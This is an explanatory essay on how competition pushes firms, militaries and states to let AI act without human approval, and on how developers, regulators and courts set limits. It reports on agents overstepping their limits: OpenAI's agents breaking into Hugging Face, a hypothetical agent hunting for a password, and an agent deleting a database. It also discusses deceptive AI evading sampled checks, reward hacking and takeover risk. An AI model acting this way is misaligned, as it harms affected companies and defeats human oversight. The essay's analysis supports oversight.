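A court rarely loses cases to a faster court, so it can refuse to use a machine it cannot question. A software company or a trading firm has less freedom. If its rivals let AI act without human approval, it may have to do the same or go out of business, even if everyone there would rather keep people in charge.

Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work, makes the strongest version of this claim. According to an essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog, Mechanize holds that people discover technologies rather than invent them, that nobody controls the path technology takes, and that full automation is both inevitable and desirable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who write about national security, make a narrower claim. They expect rivals to outpace anyone who refuses to use AI and to outmatch any armed force that lacks it.

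Cotra's 2023 blog introduction, *What we're doing here*, describes an "obsolescence regime", a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In it, a company whose managers rely on their own judgment loses to companies that let AI decide, and a country with human generals loses to one with AI generals. This arrangement can spread even if nobody likes it, as long as each manager and general would rather not lose.

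A later post on the same blog, Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring how automated a field is by what would happen to output if all the people left. Farm output would fall to zero because the tractors would stand still. A field reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something by themselves, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

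Until AI reaches supremacy, people still contribute something, so a company that removed all of them would fall behind one that kept some. But a company might find people useful for planning and too slow for approving individual decisions, so the pressure to stop asking for their approval can start well before supremacy. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years later, then supremacy within another year. At her final milestone, supremacy in making the chips, power plants and robots that AI runs on, people could no longer help with any physical goal whose success an outsider could verify. An outsider can verify that a rocket reached orbit, but not that launching it was a better use of the money than building a school.

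### Gwern's two arguments against tools

Karnofsky proposed that AI display its recommendations and leave people to act on them. Gwern argues that people who use AI this way will lose to people who let it act.

Part of the argument is economic. People who ask for driving directions want to arrive, and people who ask for stock tips want money, so a system that does the whole job is worth more to them than one that only gives advice. Human oversight also slows decisions down. In Gwern's example, it accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so making the program faster can at most double their speed.

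Gwern also describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human partners now mostly prepare openings.

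Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters, and the risk that one fault could disable a whole fleet may slow or stop the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

The other part of the argument is that AI learns better when it can act. Suppose a lab wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new glue fails. If the lab tests temperatures at random, it will typically need about 2,000 tests to find it to within one degree. A program that chooses its own tests can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in ten tests. Gwern cites general results of this kind from statistics.

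Choosing matters even more when success takes a long series of actions. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains few if any successes to learn from. An arm that can try its best guess and then adjust will improve. Programs can also learn to choose how they compute, such as which part of an image to look at again or how long to work on a hard question. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by doing nothing except report its answer. The proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

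AI's progress has largely borne out this second argument. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, began by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself, and developers now train language models heavily on the results of the models' own attempts. But a program that learns by making its own choices in training doesn't have to be given control when it is used. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind employee Aja Huang placed its stones on the board. A hospital could likewise use a program that had learned as an agent and still have doctors decide how to treat patients.

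Learning and acting are harder to separate when an AI has to learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that self-driving cars improved through much the same loop as AlphaZero, in which better driving produced better data, which further improved the driving. The cars needed more than twenty years, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because AlphaZero could lose a million practice games without hurting anyone.

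### How much does review slow things down?

The cost of keeping people in the loop depends on how long they take and how often a company asks them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, makes it possible to calculate this cost. If people account for a share r of the time a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

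1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Take an insurance claim that needs 30 minutes of processing and 30 minutes of human review. A machine that is 100 times faster does the processing in 18 seconds, but the claim still takes 30 minutes and 18 seconds. The company gets through claims only 1.98 times as fast.

If people review one claim in twenty, they spend an average of a minute and a half per claim. The average total time falls to 1.8 minutes, about 33 times as fast as before.

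| Claims that people review | Speedup with a machine 100 times faster | Speedup with a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 20 | 33 | 39 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 182 |
| None | 200 | 2,000 |

The company therefore has options between full approval and no oversight, but these become less competitive as machines improve. With the slower machine, a company that reviews one claim in twenty works at a sixth of the speed of a rival that reviews none, and with the faster machine, at about a fiftieth.

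The company can also make the reviews faster. If better tools cut each one from 30 minutes to 3, people could review every claim and the company would still work 18 times as fast as before. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't shorten the wait for any one claim, but it would let more claims go through at once. If the company can recover wrong payments, people can also check claims after it has paid them. These later checks cost money but don't slow decisions, because Amdahl's law applies only to reviews that a decision has to wait for.

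Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT interviewed in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, sees human verification as the limit on an economy full of AI agents. Agents can keep doing more work, but people can check only so much of it. The limit is tighter for some kinds of work than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, but nobody has a comparable checker for a business plan.

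AI developers face the same limit. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Cotra noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI to make AI safe. Checking everything the AIs produce would slow progress, but leaving work unchecked may give the AIs the power to take over. Checking a random one result in twenty would reduce the delay, but it would protect people from a deceptive AI only if the AI could not tell which results they would check and they could undo any harm from the rest.

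### When companies and states stop needing people

A company that falls behind loses customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the same kind of pressure could cause whole societies to lose control, even if no AI tries to seize power.

Companies and governments today have to pay attention to people because they need them. A company needs employees, who can quit. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A regime can fall if its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd.

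Once AI does managers' work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human managers loses to one that replaces them. The government can then tax automated companies and staff its offices and army with machines. It no longer needs its citizens to cooperate, so it loses less by ignoring them.

Kulveit and his co-authors cite MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. They also cite Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition can constrain large-scale outcomes even though everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. For example, a company can keep a human manager in charge this year, but after ten years most of the surviving companies may be ones that let their human managers go.

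Rules could keep competition from taking the choice away, but the governments that would write them are under the same pressure. A government that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, and companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying.

Oil states offer a partial test of this argument. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries also keep their votes and their pensions, although few of them work and none fight. Laws and habits can evidently protect people the state does not need. But the state has so far always needed other people, and many of them have parents on a pension or expect to draw one themselves. Nobody knows how well those protections would last if the state needed no one.

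### Do careless companies win?

Narayanan and Kapoor think races to cut corners are an old problem with known remedies. Garment makers, meatpackers, mining companies and early airlines competed at the expense of safety. They could because customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger and somebody else paid for the accidents. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear the costs, through inspections, liability or labeling.

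This can take a long time. In another of their examples, American steamboat boilers had been exploding for more than thirty years before Congress set up an effective inspection system in 1852. It had passed a weaker law in 1838.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety results and pulled ahead of its rivals. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, sold its self-driving unit. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo and lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. Its owner, General Motors, later gave up on the business. Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, but Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much its attitude to safety would hurt it.

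Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than safety. Even when competition rewards careful companies, it can still move decisions from people to machines. Waymo succeeded by operating cars safely without drivers.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out worse than cars. TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. The public knows which company built a car that hits someone, but researchers cannot easily tell whether a feed caused a teenager's depression, so the company that runs the feed faces few consequences for any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

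One argument is that countries have no obvious reason to race each other into careless civilian uses of AI, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. The great powers raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, and fear of accidents held the nuclear power industry back. This comparison works less well for AI agents, which can do damage anywhere the internet reaches.

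The evidence for the essay's forecasts has been mixed since it appeared in 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed another company, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect markets to fail in that kind of situation. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had found the model harder to monitor. Anthropic's decision to make automated checks the default in Claude Code fits their account better, because those checks had caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

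Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. But they based the prediction on their view that people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, and a nearly threefold difference in donations is strong evidence against that. The difference also puts pressure on charities to use AI, since one that keeps using human canvassers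 may raise $100 for every $300 that a rival raises with AI.

### Safer AI that could compete

Companies would have less reason to break safety rules if AI that left people in charge were also good business. The Cosmos Institute essay compares this to renewable energy and calls for "transformative AI that keeps the future human".

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. A city planning a bridge might use one service to design it, another to look for faults and a third to estimate the cost. People would then decide whether to go ahead. No single system would need to pursue its own plan for years. Drexler thought AI could even develop new services this way.

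Gwern lists the report as an opposing view because Drexler expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically, despite agents' advantages. Leading developers now sell general-purpose agents, which is closer to what Gwern expected. But these agents mostly work on tasks users give them and stop when the task is done, so some of the limits Drexler described still hold.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. One part would produce theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data but disagreed about a drug's side effects, the answer should reflect that uncertainty.

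Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using a Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent ordered a chemical, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the order would lead to serious harm, and the order could go ahead only if that chance was below a limit people had set. A company could do this without slowing down to human speed. Claude Code's automated check already does something similar, although it is an ordinary classifier.

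In research, Gwern's argument about learning counts against a Scientist AI. A Scientist AI could recommend the next experiment but would have to wait for somebody to run it, while an agent connected to a robotic laboratory could run it straight away. The delay might matter little in a three-year drug trial, but a lot in software research, where an experiment may take three minutes. Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan rather than a finished system, so they could not show how well a Scientist AI would compete.

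### When the slower side loses a war

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. War is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that rules can end a race, because a regulator can take away a careless company's license but has no such power over an enemy's army.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that militaries don't necessarily want to take people out of the loop but may feel they have to if their enemies do. He quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who worried about competitors who "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster".

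In a simple duel, bad but fast decisions could win. Suppose a human crew takes 60 seconds to pick a target and is right 95% of the time, while a machine takes one second and is right 70% of the time. After five seconds, the machine has had five tries and the crew has not fired yet. If the machine's mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that all five tries were wrong is only about 1 in 400. Picking the wrong target 30% of the time may be acceptable in an empty stretch of sea, but in a city, or near the border of a country with nuclear weapons, a single mistake could do more harm than winning the duel is worth.

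Scharre makes this point with a nuclear example. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. He was right, and a quick counterattack would have been a disaster for both countries. Scharre asks whether an AI in Petrov's place would have made the same judgment or launched the counterattack.

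So far, the need for speed seems to have changed military practice less than the argument predicts. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers its last 1.5 kilometers in five seconds, so machine control is nearly necessary, but the guns are used only for that purpose. Scharre said in October 2025 that drones were still largely remote-controlled, and expected the shift to autonomy to take decades. In Ukraine, some drones fly the last stretch to their targets on their own, mainly because jamming can cut the radio link, but a person has usually chosen the target first.

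Gwern predicted that the Pentagon would slide toward fully autonomous drones, partly because the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots. Militaries keep their newest weapons secret, so they may have gone further by late 2026 than the public evidence suggests.

Human decisions in war can also become nominal even when no machine fires by itself. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI comes from how people use it and over-rely on it, rather than from its growing autonomy. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the report. According to the officers, many of the strikes hit people at home at night. If so, the speed of combat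 does not explain why the officers spent so little time on each target.

### Changing the rules of the race

A single competitor may have no realistic choice, but competitors acting together do have one. Suppose two insurers must each decide whether to keep people in charge of claims. The table gives the value of each outcome to the insurer making the choice.

| | Rival keeps people | Rival delegates to AI |
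|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps people | 3 | 1 |
| Insurer delegates to AI | 4 | 2 |

Each insurer gains a point by delegating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore delegate and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept people. If a regulator imposes a 2-point penalty on delegating, an insurer that delegates gets 2 points when its rival keeps people and 0 when its rival delegates. It would get 3 or 1 by keeping people, so each insurer does better by keeping them.

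Sometimes a weaker rule is enough. If being the only insurer to delegate were worth just 2.5, because a rushed system might fail badly, each insurer would prefer to keep people making the decisions as long as it expected its rival to do the same. The two would need a way to check on each other, but no penalty.

A race between countries to build superintelligence may be like this if the winner would probably lose control of what it built. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a US–China deal that would prevent AI from suddenly speeding up AI research and make the work of the most advanced training centers public, so that each side could see what the other was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI, and they think the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts without such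 a deal, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

Competitive necessity is therefore weaker than strict necessity, because a rule that binds every competitor can remove it. For example, a law that applies to all insurers can give each of them time to review claims. Physicists could not have solved their problem by agreement, because no person can judge 30 million crossings a second.

Such a law can still fail. It won't deter a company that gains much more from delegating than it loses in penalties, or a foreign competitor that the regulator can't reach. It may also come too late, after companies have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work. And if Kulveit and his co-authors are right, legislators may by then depend too heavily on AI and its owners to pass it.

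Compliance is also easy to fake. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval looks just like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. An insurer could pay someone to click "approve" on every claim. An inspector could detect this by planting a few claims that the insurer should reject.

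## Who decides how much autonomy AI gets?

Regulators decide how much autonomy insurers' software gets when they require insurers to review every claim. Programmers make the same kind of decision when they choose whether a coding agent must ask before it acts. So many programmers now face this choice that researchers can count what they decide.

### What users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

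Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop. People who approve every command have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in. Together the two figures suggest that users moved from approving each command to supervising the agent as it worked, though they don't measure how well anyone supervised it. Experienced users may have interrupted more because they tried harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and people who never trusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

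The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during those months. If capability alone determined how long people let the agent work, the cutoff should have jumped with each release and stayed flat in between. Something besides the model must have been changing, such as how much users trusted the agent, how ambitious their projects were, or how well the rest of the product worked. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

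Running time is a crude measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. New models also reach users gradually, which could make a sudden jump look gradual. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling and people were returning from the holidays to more tightly defined work. The models had not become less capable, so the decline also suggests that users and their projects affect how long turns last. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on a software company's own data about Claude Code, likewise found that most sessions were very short, although the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

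The model also affects how much autonomy it gets. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so part of this restraint is the developer's decision, even though the user sees it as the agent's.

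One of the study's findings fits the argument that complexity pushes people out. When other companies' software acted through Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Still, many people evidently stayed involved in complex work, while others doing the same kind of work did not.

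### A new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The models could run with or without manual approval before and after that date, so the change in autonomy came from a product decision.

Anthropic's reasons were that the automated check had caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, users wanted fewer interruptions, and the agent could work for hours on large tasks. At business customers that adopted the new mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, though the most productive programmers may have been the most likely to adopt it.

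Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. For these users, the new default could reduce the agent's autonomy, because the automated mode sets aside the broadest rules and checks the commands those rules would have allowed.

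Users can go back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic did not change any default that a user had pinned. Claude Code automatically goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

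At first, large organizations had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can set a mode for the whole organization or remove the automated mode entirely. Garner Health made the automated mode the default for all 550 employees. A programmer there may therefore use an agent whose level of autonomy the employer chose from options Anthropic designed. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

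Other developers offer something similar. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a mode in which an automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The reviewer first explains the block to the agent, which can often find a safer method without involving the user. Only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption.

### The limits Microsoft wrote down

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would restrict the models it builds, even where a user wants them to do more. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, stay within the scope people have authorized, and stop when that authorization expires. They may not set their own goals, give themselves more access or hide their actions from human auditors.

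Microsoft's AI code requires a model to fail a task that it cannot finish without breaking the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Suppose a company asks an agent to update its customer records by midnight, and the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. An agent designed only to finish the task might search somebody's old messages for a password. Under the code, it should leave the update unfinished, even if the user would have preferred otherwise. The code ranks above the instructions of the business that runs the model, which rank above the user's.

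The code allows operational autonomy within those limits but rules out goal autonomy. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft promises not to let its models communicate in ways that people can't plainly understand, either in their written reasoning or with other AI systems. The company accepts that this may make its models less general, autonomous or capable. One of its proposed tests checks whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Another checks whether a model told to stop moving files leaves the finished transfers in place instead of undoing them without being asked.

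Microsoft had not trained its current models on the draft code. It planned to revise the draft after six weeks of public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027. The company also acknowledges that some authorized organizations, such as those in national security, may need capabilities that its ordinary settings don't provide. How much the code restricts autonomy will depend partly on which of these capabilities Microsoft gives them.

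### A ceiling on intelligence

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far developers may let AI exceed human ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably wants what people want, might escape human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding." Developers could raise a limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, but only after showing that they had adequate safeguards for the next stage. The main requirement for the first limit would be that people can monitor the models.

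Altman and Brockman accept much of the worry behind the argument for delegation but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that developers should hold off building a system if people could not understand or control it. In their post, they say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI prefers *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, makes the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers give a model text it hasn't seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

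loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5's loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code at about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7 (e^0.99). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76 on the same sample, or a perplexity of 2.1.

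Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for doing tasks well, which can make it much more capable without changing the loss.

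IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures that Kaplan used for some of OpenAI's older models, alongside an index of their performance on capability tests.

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people wanted. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He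 would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree much more about how to measure the limit than about whether developers can stop. Both had recently held back their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier to accept than a permanent limit, and OpenAI's post doesn't specify a level at which to stop or anyone who would enforce it.

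NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman writes that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He doesn't think the choice belongs to AI companies alone, though for now they decide when to train the next model.

### When the customer wants fewer limits

Customers may object to a developer's restrictions on its models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work.

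Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on lawmakers to settle the matter. He said in February 2026 that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy." The government also objected to letting a company set such limits, but it wanted to be free to use the model without them.

Courts have ruled both ways. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.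 On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The developer and its military customer disagreed about who should set limits on a system that, as far as the dispute shows, could run with or without those limits. A military understandably doesn't want a supplier to be able to limit a weapon during a war, but that concern has nothing to do with too much data or with decisions that nobody can follow. The customer also had considerable power to penalize the developer for refusing.

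### What lawmakers require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents, but all three require safeguards. For example, someone who applies for a loan under the contract or consent exception can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

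A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to accept someone. Whether the article applies depends on what role people had in the decision and how it affected someone, so it covers a three-line rule and an enormous network equally.

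Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law classes many systems that employers use for hiring and lenders use to judge credit as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The article generally doesn't require them to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

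Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Medsker and Virmani (2026) report in *The accountability vacuum* that a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028. Lawmakers have therefore left more of these choices to companies for longer.

Anthropic opposes laws that make people approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but Article 14 takes much the same approach for most systems.

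Utah plans to give an AI more autonomy in stages in a medical pilot that began on October 5, 2026. The AI, from Nolla Health, can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

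Those numbers give some protection against common mistakes but much less against rare ones. If the AI chose a harmful treatment for 1 patient in 100, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one such case among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. If it did so for 1 patient in 1,000, the chances would be only about 10% and 39%. Physicians would also have to recognize the mistake. That may be good enough for acne creams, but the same schedule would be a poor way to approve an AI that prescribed drugs with rare and deadly side effects.

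A physician has to approve the AI's 100th prescription beforehand but not its 101st, even though the AI could issue both in exactly the same way. Regulators chose that cutoff, and they could tighten the review again if the results were bad.

Governments have been much slower to set limits for weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until there is an agreement, each government can decide how much autonomy to give its weapons,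 within the existing laws of war.

Lawsuits can also influence how much freedom developers give their agents. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and so treats OpenAI as responsible for what its agents did.

### How far "choice" explains it

The psychologist Joshua Greene questioned whether an AI could make any decision that a person had not in some sense delegated to it. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes his example of a walking robot, whose operator doesn't choose where each foot lands but has accepted that the robot will. Medsker and Virmani apply the same idea to failures. When an agent deletes a company's database, people designed its training, gave it permission to delete things, and put it to work. Medsker and Virmani object to attributing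 the loss to the agent's "autonomous" behavior because the word draws attention away from those people.

Greene, however, noted that an employer who tells someone to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't kill anybody or spend all the company's money. He asked how anyone can delegate something to a flexible machine without delegating everything. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but people gave them tools and a task and chose the conditions that made the attack possible. That choice is enough to hold a developer responsible for poor safeguards, but it is weaker than the choice to switch on automatic approval.

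Developers share the choice with employers, users and lawmakers. For Claude Code to change a file without asking, Anthropic has to offer a mode that allows it, the employer has to leave that mode available, the programmer has to keep it on, and the law has to permit it. Each of these parties can restrict the agent in principle, but programmers got around approval prompts by writing broad rules, and the Pentagon punished a supplier for insisting on limits. A developer that refuses to drop its limits may also lose the work to one that agrees.

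The cases above show that the technology doesn't determine how much autonomy an AI system gets. A keyboard shortcut can change a system's autonomy without changing what the system can do.

But nearly all of these cases involve decisions that people can understand. A programmer can read a command to delete a folder, and a doctor can judge an acne prescription, so people can keep such decisions or hand them over as they like. Yampolskiy told Conn that people had in many ways already surrendered control of stock trading, power plants and electric grids, because they cannot react quickly enough or keep thousands of variables in mind. He was content with that as long as the machines made the decisions people would make with enough intelligence, data and time. Regulators can slow a stock market down, but nobody can run an electric grid at the speed of human deliberation.

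Only Microsoft's draft code and OpenAI's proposal deal directly with systems that people cannot follow. Both companies would give up some capability to avoid building them, but Microsoft has not yet trained a model on its code, and OpenAI has not yet specified what level of capability would be too high.
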